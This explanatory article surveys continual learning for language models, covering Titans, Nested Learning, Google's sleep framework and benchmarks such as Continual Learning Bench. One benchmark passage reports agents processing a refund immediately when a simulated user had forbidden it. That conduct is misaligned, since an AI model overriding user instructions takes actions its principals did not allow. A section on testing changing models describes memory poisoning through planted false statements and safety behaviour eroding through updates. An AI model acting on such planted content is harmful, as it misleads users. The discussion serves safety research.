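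Both methods need a separate training run for everything the model learns. *Internalizer* (2026) avoids this with a second network, which reads a document of up to 4,096 tokens and produces a LoRA adapter for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With the adapter and no document in context, the model's top prediction for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The test supplied the correct text up to each token, so one mistake couldn't lead to others. If the errors were independent, the model would get all 20 tokens of a short sentence right only about 4% of the time, so an adapter like this would be risky for storing text that must be recalled exactly, such as a contract. Reciting a document is also easier than applying it, as the reversal curse shows.

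### Why your corrections don't change the weights

Even if these methods worked perfectly, a provider would have good reasons not to train a model on each user's conversations.

One problem with changing the weights for each user is the cost of running the model. Providers process many users' requests together, so the hardware reads each shared weight once for the whole group. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* points out that separate weights would undo this saving. A private copy of a model the size of DeepSeek v4 Flash would also take up 284 GB, even at one byte per weight. Adapters are far smaller, but the provider still has to store them, load them and do part of the calculation separately for each user.

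Privacy is a bigger concern if users share the updated weights. A model can repeat text it was trained on, so one customer's budget might turn up in another customer's answer. A separate adapter for each customer would largely prevent this, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from planting false information in a web page that the assistant reads. Saved notes have the same weakness, but a user can find and delete a suspicious note because notes, unlike adapters, are readable.

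Deleting a single fact from the weights is hard, even when it is clear which fact to delete. The provider can discard a whole adapter, but to remove only Priya's approval, it would probably have to train a new one from all the other records. It would then have to keep those records, which defeats much of the purpose of storing them in the weights. Training the model to give a different answer can damage its other answers. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 a hundred changed facts, its accuracy on related questions whose answers should have stayed the same fell from 54.13% to 10.04%. Adding examples of what not to change brought accuracy back to 52.07%, but someone has to come up with those examples.

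Every update also creates a model that nobody has tested. Training on harmless news stories reduced Llama's ability to decline unanswerable questions from 81% to 69%. A provider can check for such side effects before it releases a new version to everyone, but it can't run the same tests every night on millions of personal versions.

These obstacles are smaller when many people share an update. The essay on the learning overhang suggests that companies might pay for a model trained on their own code, documents and internal messages. The provider could prepare and test each version in advance and spread the cost over all the employees. Some experimental architectures would instead update part of themselves during use, which makes advance testing even harder.

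### Does retraining count as learning from experience?

Training a new version of a model mostly on recent web text is more like publishing a new edition of an encyclopedia than learning from experience, because the model did nothing to gather the text.

A developer might train the next version of a model on records of thousands of tasks that the current one attempted, rewarding the approaches that succeeded. The new version would be better because of what the old one did, so it seems fair to call this learning from experience, even though the developer chooses which experiences to use and the benefit may arrive months later.

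If enough people correct the same mistake as the user whose firm starts its financial year on 1 April, and the developer trains on their conversations, the next version may learn to ask when a firm's year begins before it draws a chart. A model wouldn't learn that habit from a note about one firm. But the new version still wouldn't know that this firm's year begins in April, and the developer would have good reason to keep such details out of shared weights. The new version would also still score zero for long-term storage.

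## Models designed to go on learning

Retraining a model every few months lets it learn slowly from experiences that a developer has collected. The brain can also learn quickly from a single event. Several experimental designs, most from one group at Google, copy this combination of slow and fast learning by letting some of the model's weights change while it is in use.

### A fast learner and a slow one

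In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need two ways of learning. Suppose a child who knows that birds fly sees a penguin at the zoo. She has to learn enough from this one experience to remember it, without letting it distort her general idea of birds. A system with only one learning speed will do at least one of these jobs badly.

In their complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus does the first job by storing each episode quickly, in groups of neurons that, according to Transformer, overlap relatively little. The neocortex does the second by changing its connections gradually. The hippocampus replays recent episodes, especially during sleep, and the neocortex absorbs them a little at a time, mixed with other experiences. This lets the child learn about penguins without forgetting what she knows about sparrows.

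AI designers have borrowed from this theory to different degrees. Test-time training and Titans pair a fast learner with a part that stays fixed, but nothing passes from one to the other. Nested Learning adds parts that learn at speeds in between, and Google's sleep framework adds replay.

### Updating weights while reading

A standard transformer stores a key and a value for every token, so its cache grows with the text. In test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues developed, a small network of fixed size takes over this job. As the model reads, it trains the small network to produce each token's value when given its key:

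new memory = old memory − θ × gradient of (output for the key − value)²

This is the usual training rule, with θ as the learning rate, but the model applies it to the user's text and updates only one part of itself. To recall something, the model feeds a query into the small network and uses the output.

Suppose the memory is a single number, the month in which a firm's financial year starts. It begins at 1, for January, and the text gives April, or 4. With a key of 1, the gradient is 2 × (1 − 4) = −6, so if θ is 0.25, the memory rises by 1.5, from 1 to 2.5. A second mention of April raises it to 3.25 and a third to 3.63. If the text had given January, the gradient would have been zero and the memory would not have changed.

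A real memory of this kind holds many associations in the same weights, so storing one can disturb another. It also lasts for only one sequence of text, after which the small network returns to its starting weights. Google researchers later used the method as a baseline in models with 340 to 760 million weights. They found that it predicted text better than a standard transformer but lost details as the text grew longer.

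### Titans and surprise

Those researchers, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, started from the observation that people remember surprising events better. They use the gradient as a measure of surprise, because it is large when the memory's output is far from the right value. Their rule has two steps:

surprise = η × previous surprise − θ × gradient

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + surprise

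The first step carries some of the earlier surprise forward. Suppose the text mentions April once and then moves on to other subjects, so the gradient for the financial year is zero from then on. If η is 0.5 and α is 0, the memory still rises from 2.5 to 3.25, then to 3.63, and eventually settles at 4, so one mention is now enough. Behrouz and colleagues added this term so that the model would also remember what follows a surprising moment. In the equation, however, the term only repeats the earlier correction and does not itself record the later words.

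The α in the second step makes the memory decay. If α were 0.01 for every token, 37% of a memory would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. To keep half of it for a million tokens, α would have to average less than one millionth. The model sets α, η and θ separately for each token, using rules it learned in training, so it can keep a memory for a long time or clear everything when the subject changes. Removing the decay lowered the memory's accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%.

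In the most successful version for long texts, the model reads the text in segments. It looks up each segment in the memory, puts the results in front of the segment, and applies attention to both. It then uses the output of attention to update the memory. The table shows how often different models found a particular word hidden in a long text. Mamba2 and DeltaNet are other designs with a fixed-size memory.

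| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | 78.8% | 28.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba2 | 42.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 46.2% | 20.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Titans, memory alone | 90.4% | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Titans, memory and attention | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The comparison leaves out ordinary transformers, which are good at this kind of search. The researchers also report that Titans beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through very long texts, both with and without fine-tuning for the test.

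The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. The long-text tests put the question in the same sequence as the material. A developer could save the changed memory for the next session, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

Researchers outside Google have had mixed results with the design. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had to rebuild it from a paper that left out important details, because Google had not released the code. Their version was about as accurate as an ordinary model at filling in missing words in news articles (5.5% against 5.6%) and slightly worse at predicting which film a person would watch next. The memory did help, since the model did worse on both tasks without it.

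Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory could keep learning by itself, by freezing the rest of the model and updating only the memory on further news articles. After 50 passes through the articles, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it then slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen part may keep producing keys and values that no longer suit the changed memory. The result is some evidence that attaching a changeable memory to a fixed model isn't enough for lasting learning. It doesn't refute Google's results on long texts, because Di Nepi's models were small and read only 32 to 128 tokens at a time.

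### Parts that learn at different speeds

Titans updates its memory with every token but never changes its main network during use. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes a chain of blocks that update at intervals between these two extremes. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. Each block accumulates corrections over its interval, then applies them to its weights all at once. The faster block adapts to the current document, while the slower one changes a tenth as often and so should be harder to disturb.

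The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle. Its rules for producing keys and values and for setting the learning rate are memories that change as the model processes text, whereas in Titans these rules are fixed after training. The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights. According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, the researchers also replaced the fixed blocks of an 8-billion-weight Llama model with blocks that update, and trained it on a further 15 billion tokens.

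One test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not learned in training. A model was given material on one language and then the other, and had to translate from both into English. It lost most of what it had gained when it used ordinary in-context learning, but with three levels of updating blocks it did nearly as well as when it was given each language alone. This is encouraging, but two languages are a very short sequence compared with what a person learns over a working life.

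Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) announced in *Introducing Nested Learning* that the approach could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper itself is more cautious, describing forgetting as a natural consequence of limited capacity, because a full network has to discard something to store anything new. Bing Liu, who wrote the textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that the method was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less." Behrouz said that it might be enough to solve continual learning, but that he doubted it.

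Hope's slower blocks could in principle carry what they learn into later sessions, but the tests mostly use long inputs and short series of tasks. No independent team appears to have reproduced the results. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the design to images and uses a simpler kind of memory, so it doesn't test the original claims about language.

### Google's sleep framework

If limited capacity causes forgetting, one remedy is to add capacity. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this during periods when the model takes in no new text. Google Research announced the method in October 2026, although an early version of the paper had been public since September 2025.

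While awake, the model reads and stores new information in its context and its fast blocks. Sleep begins when a fast block is due to update, since the update could erase what the block holds. The model then consolidates its memory:

1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't use them yet.
2. It adds an expert to the next slower block. This is a small set of weights, much like a LoRA adapter, that a part called a router can switch on when needed.
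3. The model as it was before the change acts as the teacher. The student is the same model with the fast block's new weights and the added expert. Training changes only the expert, until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. The fast block switches to its new weights, and the model clears any experts that earlier sleeps had added to that block.

In the third step, the student writes text and the teacher's probabilities show it where to improve, as in the self-distillation methods that other researchers use. The student also practises continuing passages that the teacher wrote, and earns this reward:

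reward = γ × (1 if the meaning matches, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text)

The edits are the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If there are too many, the second part is zero. If γ is 0.5, a 20-token continuation with the right meaning and two edits scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

The older weights stay frozen, so consolidation can't overwrite them. In the 1995 theory, by contrast, the cortex works new experiences into the same connections that hold its old knowledge. Consolidation only postpones the capacity problem, because each transfer frees space in the fast blocks, but the slowest block has no slower block to transfer its memories to. In practice, the researchers suggest building the spare experts in from the start and activating them one by one, so the supply is limited.

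The second phase, dreaming, builds on SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. The model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned, with a randomly chosen expert switched on to bring in unrelated knowledge. It keeps the texts that would change its weights most, plus a few random ones, and learns from them as in SEAL. Somebody still has to supply the tests that show which texts helped, although Behrouz and colleagues describe this as improvement without human supervision.

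The researchers repeated SEAL's experiment, in which a model answers questions about passages that are no longer in its context:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passage alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |

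These memories remain after the text they came from is gone, which the Titans experiments never showed. But most of the gain comes from dreaming. The full method beats SEAL by only two or three points and still gets more than half of the questions wrong.

The most striking result is an 80% success rate on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and 0% for in-context learning. However, the model had only 1 billion weights, and the test used just eight puzzles, after the researchers had removed those that were too hard under standard settings. With five attempts at each puzzle, the lead over SEAL was 32 correct attempts to 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

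On BABILong, a fine-tuned model with sleep remained almost perfect up to 10 million tokens, while Titans declined sharply after about 1 million. Without fine-tuning, all the small models did much worse. Qwen3-8B made a useful gain in reasoning rather than memory. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

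It is also unclear how often the slowest part should learn. Behrouz and colleagues found that updating it more often worsened results on long texts, which fits the theory that a slow learner protects old knowledge. The essay on the learning overhang reports the opposite result for the earlier Nested Learning experiments. Independent tests of the sleep framework could help settle this, but none seem to exist. A paper from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland has almost the same title, *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, but Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep* presents it as separate work on the same question.

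### What has reached users

No leading developer is known to have released a model that makes lasting changes to its weights while people use it. At the start of 2026, Transformer reported that companies froze the weights of their most advanced models on release. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static." The announcement claims that sleep lets models continuously learn new facts, but sleep is a research method, and the largest models in the paper had 8 billion weights.

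According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has mentioned Titans as something the company could build into future Gemini models. Titans would be easier to offer than Hope because each user would need a separate copy of only a small memory, whereas almost all of Hope's weights can change during a session. Titans still needs extra computation for every update and a second set of numbers, as large as the memory, to track surprise.

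### Testing a model that keeps changing

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it refuses dangerous requests, admits uncertainty and follows instructions. The results apply to one set of weights. If the weights change in use, the model people are talking to in June may not be the one that passed in January. A memory that resets after each session limits the problem, since every session starts from the tested model. With lasting memory, each user's copy can change in a different way.

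This can happen without anyone intending harm. Training on harmless news stories made one Llama model worse at declining unanswerable questions. Behrouz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which models learned from their own better-informed answers. The models stopped expressing uncertainty, and their performance on unfamiliar problems fell by up to 40%. Small risks also add up. If each nightly update had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a particular safeguard, about 31% of copies would lose it at some point within a year.

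People could also manipulate such a system by feeding it false statements. A system that stores surprising statements most strongly may be especially vulnerable, since false statements are often surprising.

A developer could repeat a short set of the tests after every consolidation, compare the results with those of the released version, and return to an earlier copy if the model had become less safe. The developer should run each test on a copy of the model and then delete the copy, because a model that learns while it is being tested may learn the test. With millions of personal versions, the developer could test only a sample and might miss the few that had changed most.

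Developers can also limit what may change. Titans and the sleep framework's consolidation phase already keep most weights fixed, though to protect knowledge rather than safety. If new learning is stored in separate experts, a developer can switch them off and recover the tested model. But while an expert is switched on, it can affect unrelated answers, as a LoRA adapter can. A more direct approach would be to limit changes in behaviour. For instance, the system could reject any update that shifts its answers to a fixed set of sensitive questions by more than a certain amount, though this would protect only the behaviour those questions cover.

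Testing the learning process before release would catch some problems that neither of these measures would. The developer could give many copies of the model several months of simulated use, some of it from users trying to corrupt them, and then run the safety tests on every copy. This works best if the rules for learning are fixed, as they are in Titans. In Hope, the rules change with what the model reads, so two copies that start identical may later learn different things from the same conversation.

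## Testing whether systems improve with experience

An agent can store every lesson from its past work and still do its tenth job no better than its first. Suppose it spends a week answering questions about a firm's sales database. On Friday, it could pass a delayed-recall test, such as naming the column that holds the prices, by reading its notes. Its employer cares more about whether Friday's answers are faster or more accurate than they would have been if the agent had started that morning.

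Capability is a model's score on a task, and learning is how much earlier tasks change that score. A model that scores 90% on each of ten tasks is more useful than one that climbs from 40% to 70% over the same ten, but only the second has learned. Most benchmarks treat each task as independent, so they measure only capability. A model can do well on them without learning from experience, as Asawa (2026) pointed out in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*.

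### Transfer and forgetting

The standard measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. A system learns *T* tasks in a row, and after each one the examiner tests it on all of them. R(*i*,*j*) is its score on task *j* after learning task *i*, and b(*j*) is its score on task *j* before learning anything. The measures are:

average accuracy = average of R(*T*,*j*) over all tasks

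backward transfer = average of R(*T*,*j*) − R(*j*,*j*) over all tasks except the last

forward transfer = average of R(*j*−1,*j*) − b(*j*) over all tasks except the first

Here are invented scores for an agent that learns to process invoices, then expense claims, then refunds:

| | Invoices | Expense claims | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After invoices | 80% | 35% | 20% |
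| After expense claims | 70% | 85% | 40% |
| After refunds | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, about 77%. Accuracy has fallen by 20 points on invoices and 5 on expense claims since the agent first learned them, so backward transfer averages −12.5 points. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer averages 17.5 points, because the agent was already 15 points better at expense claims and 20 points better at refunds when it started to learn them.

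Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used these measures on a small network that learned to read handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Its final accuracy was 83% when examples from all the tasks were shuffled together, but 53% when it learned one task at a time. Going through each task's examples five times instead of once lowered the one-at-a-time accuracy to 43%, with backward transfer of −40 points, so extra practice on each new task further reduced accuracy on the earlier ones.

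A model with fixed weights and no notes gets a backward transfer of zero because it has learned nothing that it could forget, so a score of zero isn't necessarily good. Filling in the full table for twenty tasks also takes 400 tests, which is a lot of work when each test is long, and the agent must not learn from the tests.

Benchmarks for agents therefore usually score each task as the agent does it. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) defines the goal as the highest average performance over the whole sequence of tasks. If an agent forgets a skill, it scores lower on tasks that need that skill until it relearns it. But if an old task never comes up again, the average can't reveal that the agent has forgotten how to do it.

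### Why a control run is necessary

Scores can also rise because the later tasks happen to be easier. To rule this out, the examiner needs a control run, in which the same system does the same tasks but starts each one without any experience of the others. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use such a control to calculate what they call gain. (Their benchmark is separate from the similarly named CL-bench, which tests learning from a single context.)

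gain = score with earlier experience − score of the same system starting afresh

A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) ÷ (maximum − average without)

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.375 on questions about a database when it could see its earlier work, and 0.163 when it started fresh on each question. The maximum score was 1, so seeing its earlier work gave it about 25% of the possible gain (0.212 out of 0.837).

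### Six tasks with something to discover

Each task in Continual Learning Bench contains a pattern that a model can't have learned in training and has to learn as it works. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help. The last column below shows the normalised gain, calculated from the published totals, for the best system overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context.

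| Task | Jobs | What the system can discover | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast furniture sales | 12 | How fast demand grows for different products and cities | 71% |
| Answer questions about a database | 40 | What the cryptic names mean, and that one product group has prices in cents and the others in dollars | 25% |
| Map radio transmitters | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment | 24% |
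| Fix bugs in two software projects | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | 23% |
| Predict survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which patient traits matter across five studies that record them differently | 7% |
| Play poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed habits | 3% |

The high figure for sales may be partly due to the system having more data rather than getting better at forecasting. Each year the system receives data for only one of three shops, and older data disappears unless the system has saved it.

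The researchers compared several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context window. Another gives the model a notepad, which it rewrites as it works. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each job. Claude Code and Codex compact their history as it grows. The table shows the systems built on two of the models, with the researchers' 95% margins of error. The figures come from the leaderboard on the *Continual Learning Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark.

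| Model and memory | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
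| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, no dedicated memory system was clearly better than keeping the full history. They go further and conclude that the full history works better. ACE did worse than the full history and cost more than three times as much, but Mem0 matched the full history on the same model and is slightly ahead on the leaderboard. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 is twice as large on the leaderboard as in the paper, so small differences in rank mean little.

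More capable models didn't reliably learn more. With the full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%.

Five of the 12 systems in the study played poker worse with experience than without it, although their opponent followed fixed rules they could have learned to exploit. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands when it treated every hand as its first, but only 115 with a notepad.

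The control runs add some uncertainty, because the researchers ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it. On the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4's total control score ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 across the memory systems it was paired with, even though the memory was empty. That spread is large compared with most of the gains on the task, and some of it is probably due to chance. Mem0 had the largest gain, 3.0, partly because its control score was the lowest.

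### Failing to update beliefs

Asawa and colleagues report that systems often held on to early mistakes even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The database task tests this well because a migration after question 20 introduces new prices, renames one table and leaves some outdated columns in place. A system that relies on what it learned earlier will then query the wrong data.

The paper also describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent let its latest result outweigh everything it knew about long-run demand. In the sales task, the agent decided that it had forecast too many sales in New York and predicted that a bed frame would sell about 228 units a year for the next five years. A year later, it decided that its forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 units to 580.

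In the disease task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the information to define 28 of them, but the agent's notes from earlier studies could have helped. Instead of using them, the agent decided that those groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates. It scored almost nothing for that study.

The timing of gains is used to separate plasticity from stability. Each task has phases, such as a new poker opponent or a migrated database. Gain on the first job of a phase counts as stability, because the system has only older experience to use, and gain on later jobs counts as plasticity. Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable, while Claude Code and the systems that kept the full history adapted fastest within a phase. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability. But these estimates depend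 on very few jobs. The database task has only two phases, and on the first question of all, the system has no earlier experience to use.

### Streams built for reuse

Even a good memory can't help much if the tasks in a stream have little in common, so *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls how the tasks are related. In its compositional streams, solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier tasks are useful again later. For example, an agent might first write a function that converts dates and later build a calendar that needs one. In its naive streams, earlier work isn't guaranteed to be useful later. The tasks cover programming, online research, and understanding and reasoning about language.

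The agents go through the stream of tasks twice and also attempt held-out tasks. Roughly, the first pass measures plasticity, the second stability, and the held-out tasks generalisation. All the memory designs keep the model's weights fixed. The researchers also built their own design, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable.

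Shu and colleagues found that memory designs differed little on naive streams but showed clearer differences in plasticity on compositional streams. Memory often helped little on naive streams and held-out tasks, and sometimes made performance worse. A design that reuses recent solutions well may thus be no better on unfamiliar work, and the researchers conclude that memory designs still need to balance plasticity with stable reuse. A low gain on a random collection of tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't learn.

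*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also arranges its tasks to reward reuse, ordering five streams of 100 subtasks by difficulty and by how much an agent can reuse skills. It compares doing the subtasks in sequence with doing each one independently. Working in sequence generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by model and subject. Work at a firm rarely arrives in such a convenient order, so the results may overstate what an agent would learn there.

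### A board game with human players

Human baselines are rare in these tests. Snorkel AI is still working on one for some of the tasks in Continual Learning Bench. The research organisation Epoch AI has one for *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. An agent plays the first five days of the game ten times, and each time it can achieve up to 21 objectives that it has to discover for itself. Only the better of its last two playthroughs counts, so it can use the first eight to experiment. The system compacts the context several times in each playthrough, so the agent has to take notes to be sure of keeping specific information.

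The control is a separate run with only two playthroughs, in which the agent has to score as high as possible immediately. In July 2026, the ten-playthrough runs did the same as the controls or worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three.

This is good evidence that note-taking agents can now learn from practice. It also suggests that Continual Learning Bench may understate what current systems can do, since its leaderboard still had no model newer than Opus 4.7 in November 2026. However, some of the improvement could come from the set-up, because Epoch AI clarified the instructions in August and later also tried a version in which an agent could delegate games to other agents.

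Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game from the benchmark creators' networks, and two dropped out. Participants played through a text interface much like the agents' and were paid $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. The best person achieved all 21 objectives. GPT-6 Astra was the first model whose average was higher than the median person's.

A high score like Astra's doesn't show how much practice contributed. Learning is even harder to isolate in people, because researchers can't erase their memories for a control run. Epoch AI instead compared each person's last two playthroughs with their first two. This may exaggerate human learning, since people knew the early games wouldn't count, although their records showed that they tried in earnest from the start.

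Astra's first results also showed how one discovery can distort a score. Astra, like the best human player, had learned to exploit a card that let players skip much of the game's planning. Epoch AI called this legitimate but banned the card because it wanted to test more than whether a player could find one trick.

An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. Raising the number of playthroughs to 18 made little difference, but people may need dozens to master the game.

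### How new lessons can harm old work

An agent that keeps notes can have a problem similar to catastrophic forgetting. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context window. A useful old note may still be stored but left out of the context window because a newer one takes its place.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measured this kind of interference in an agent that repairs code. The agent saved instructions as it worked, and an instruction that helped with one family of problems could hurt another. Over 27 pairs of streams in random order, storing and retrieving instructions separately for each family raised average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.063 compared with one shared memory and by 0.055 compared with a memory that was never updated. The agent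 with the shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the agent that never updated its memory.

Building up notes gradually can also be worse than writing them all at once. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents drew lessons from records of past tasks. They scored 17 to 38 points lower when they updated the lessons batch by batch than when they wrote them from all the records at once. This resembles the difference between sequential and shuffled training in the digit experiment, even though no weights changed. One remedy is to keep the original records so that agents can check their lessons against them.

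Another remedy is to test every change on old tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) studied programs that repeatedly improve an agent on command-line tasks. The improvements built on one another only when the program also checked that each change hadn't made the agent worse at something else.

Such protection can slow learning, but it doesn't always. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) compares two versions of a method that adapts the software around a model. One version favours new tasks, and the other puts more weight on preserving old abilities:

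| Stream | Version | Final average | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Favours new tasks | 76.1% | 0.40% |
| Text | Protects old abilities | 70.7% | 0.27% |
| Text and images | Favours new tasks | 68.0% | 0.81% |
| Text and images | Protects old abilities | 68.9% | 0.22% |

The protective version forgot very slightly less on the text stream, but its final score was more than five points lower. On the mixed stream, it did better on both measures.

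### What can distort the results

The order of tasks affects how much a system learns. With the memory system *LifeMem* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped together but 39.6 when tasks came in random order. Waiting until there were five experiences from the same kind of task before adding them to memory raised the random-order score to 41.6. A benchmark with only one order could therefore favour a system by luck. Asawa and colleagues reduce this problem by varying the order within each phase where the task allows it.

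Information can also leak from one task to the next without the agent remembering anything. In *When Does Memory Help?*, a simulated user tells an agent something in one episode but forbids it to act on it yet, and a later episode tests whether the agent can use the information. In early trials, some agents processed a refund straight away, and the later test found the refund in the records and counted it as a success. The final version counts a success only if the correct change happens during the test episode. It also checks beforehand that the answer doesn't appear in the test's instructions or the starting records. These precautions matter for any benchmark in which files or databases persist between tasks.

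Leakage of test material into training can make a model appear to learn less from experience. Continual Learning Bench takes its software bugs from public projects, so a model may already know some of the code, which would raise its control score.

A strong model may also have little room to improve. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), an earlier benchmark that arranges programming problems into sequences, scores each problem as solved or unsolved. Asawa and colleagues consider that measure saturated for leading systems. Their own bug-fixing task also scores how few steps the agent takes, so a model that can already solve every problem can still improve its score. Normalised gain helps compare strong and weak systems, but it becomes unstable near the maximum score. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 counts as a gain of 40%, but chance alone could produce a rise that small.

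The streams are also short. Tasks in Continual Learning Bench range from 12 forecasts to 120 poker hands, so problems that develop over months may never appear in such tests. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with fixed weights can become less reliable after release because it keeps compressing its history, searching a growing memory store and revising old facts. Newer benchmarks are larger or more demanding. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) grades agents on realistic office collaboration against 16,125 criteria, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether experience with one machine learning experiment helps an agent with the next.

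The biggest gap is that nobody seems to have given a model that updates its weights and a note-taking agent the same series of jobs and measured which one improves more. Continual Learning Bench accepts weight-updating models, but the researchers have tested only systems that rely on context, notes or retrieval. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark intended for all these approaches, but it mainly tests whether a system absorbs new information and revises outdated beliefs. Zheng and colleagues compared training with prompting, but they too were teaching facts.

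## The argument that missing continual learning is the main limit on AI

Without a direct comparison between systems that update their weights and systems that don't, the debate over how much continual learning matters relies mostly on personal experience, analogies, and what companies spend money on. Many participants call the missing ability a "bottleneck," but they mean different things by it.

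### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

Someone who uses the word may be making any of these claims:

1. Models score lower on storing new memories than on any other ability.
2. A system can't be generally intelligent unless it can keep learning.
3. The lack of this ability limits useful work today more than any other weakness does.
4. Adding the ability would bring large gains.

Each of these claims can be true while the next one is false. A low score on an ability doesn't make that ability necessary. The amnesic patient H.M. would have failed most of the storage tests, yet he kept his intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues can treat storage as necessary because they define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, who has that ability.

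An ability can also be necessary without being the main limit on a system today. A bookkeeping system needs memory, but if it misreads scanned invoices, remembering them won't make it a good bookkeeper.

Even removing the worst limit may achieve little. Suppose a warehouse can pack 10 orders an hour, label 12 and load 100. Packing is the bottleneck, but a machine that packs 100 an hour would raise output only to 12, because labelling would then be the bottleneck.

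Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" to AGI. It is the weakest of the abilities they scored, and their definition of AGI requires it, but we can't infer from either fact what limits useful work.

### Patel's attempts to coach a model

The best-known argument about useful work comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel says he spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models to make his podcast transcripts readable, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These short, text-only jobs should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The bigger problem was that the results did not improve, because he had no way to give a model general feedback and have it get better over the following months, as his human editors had.

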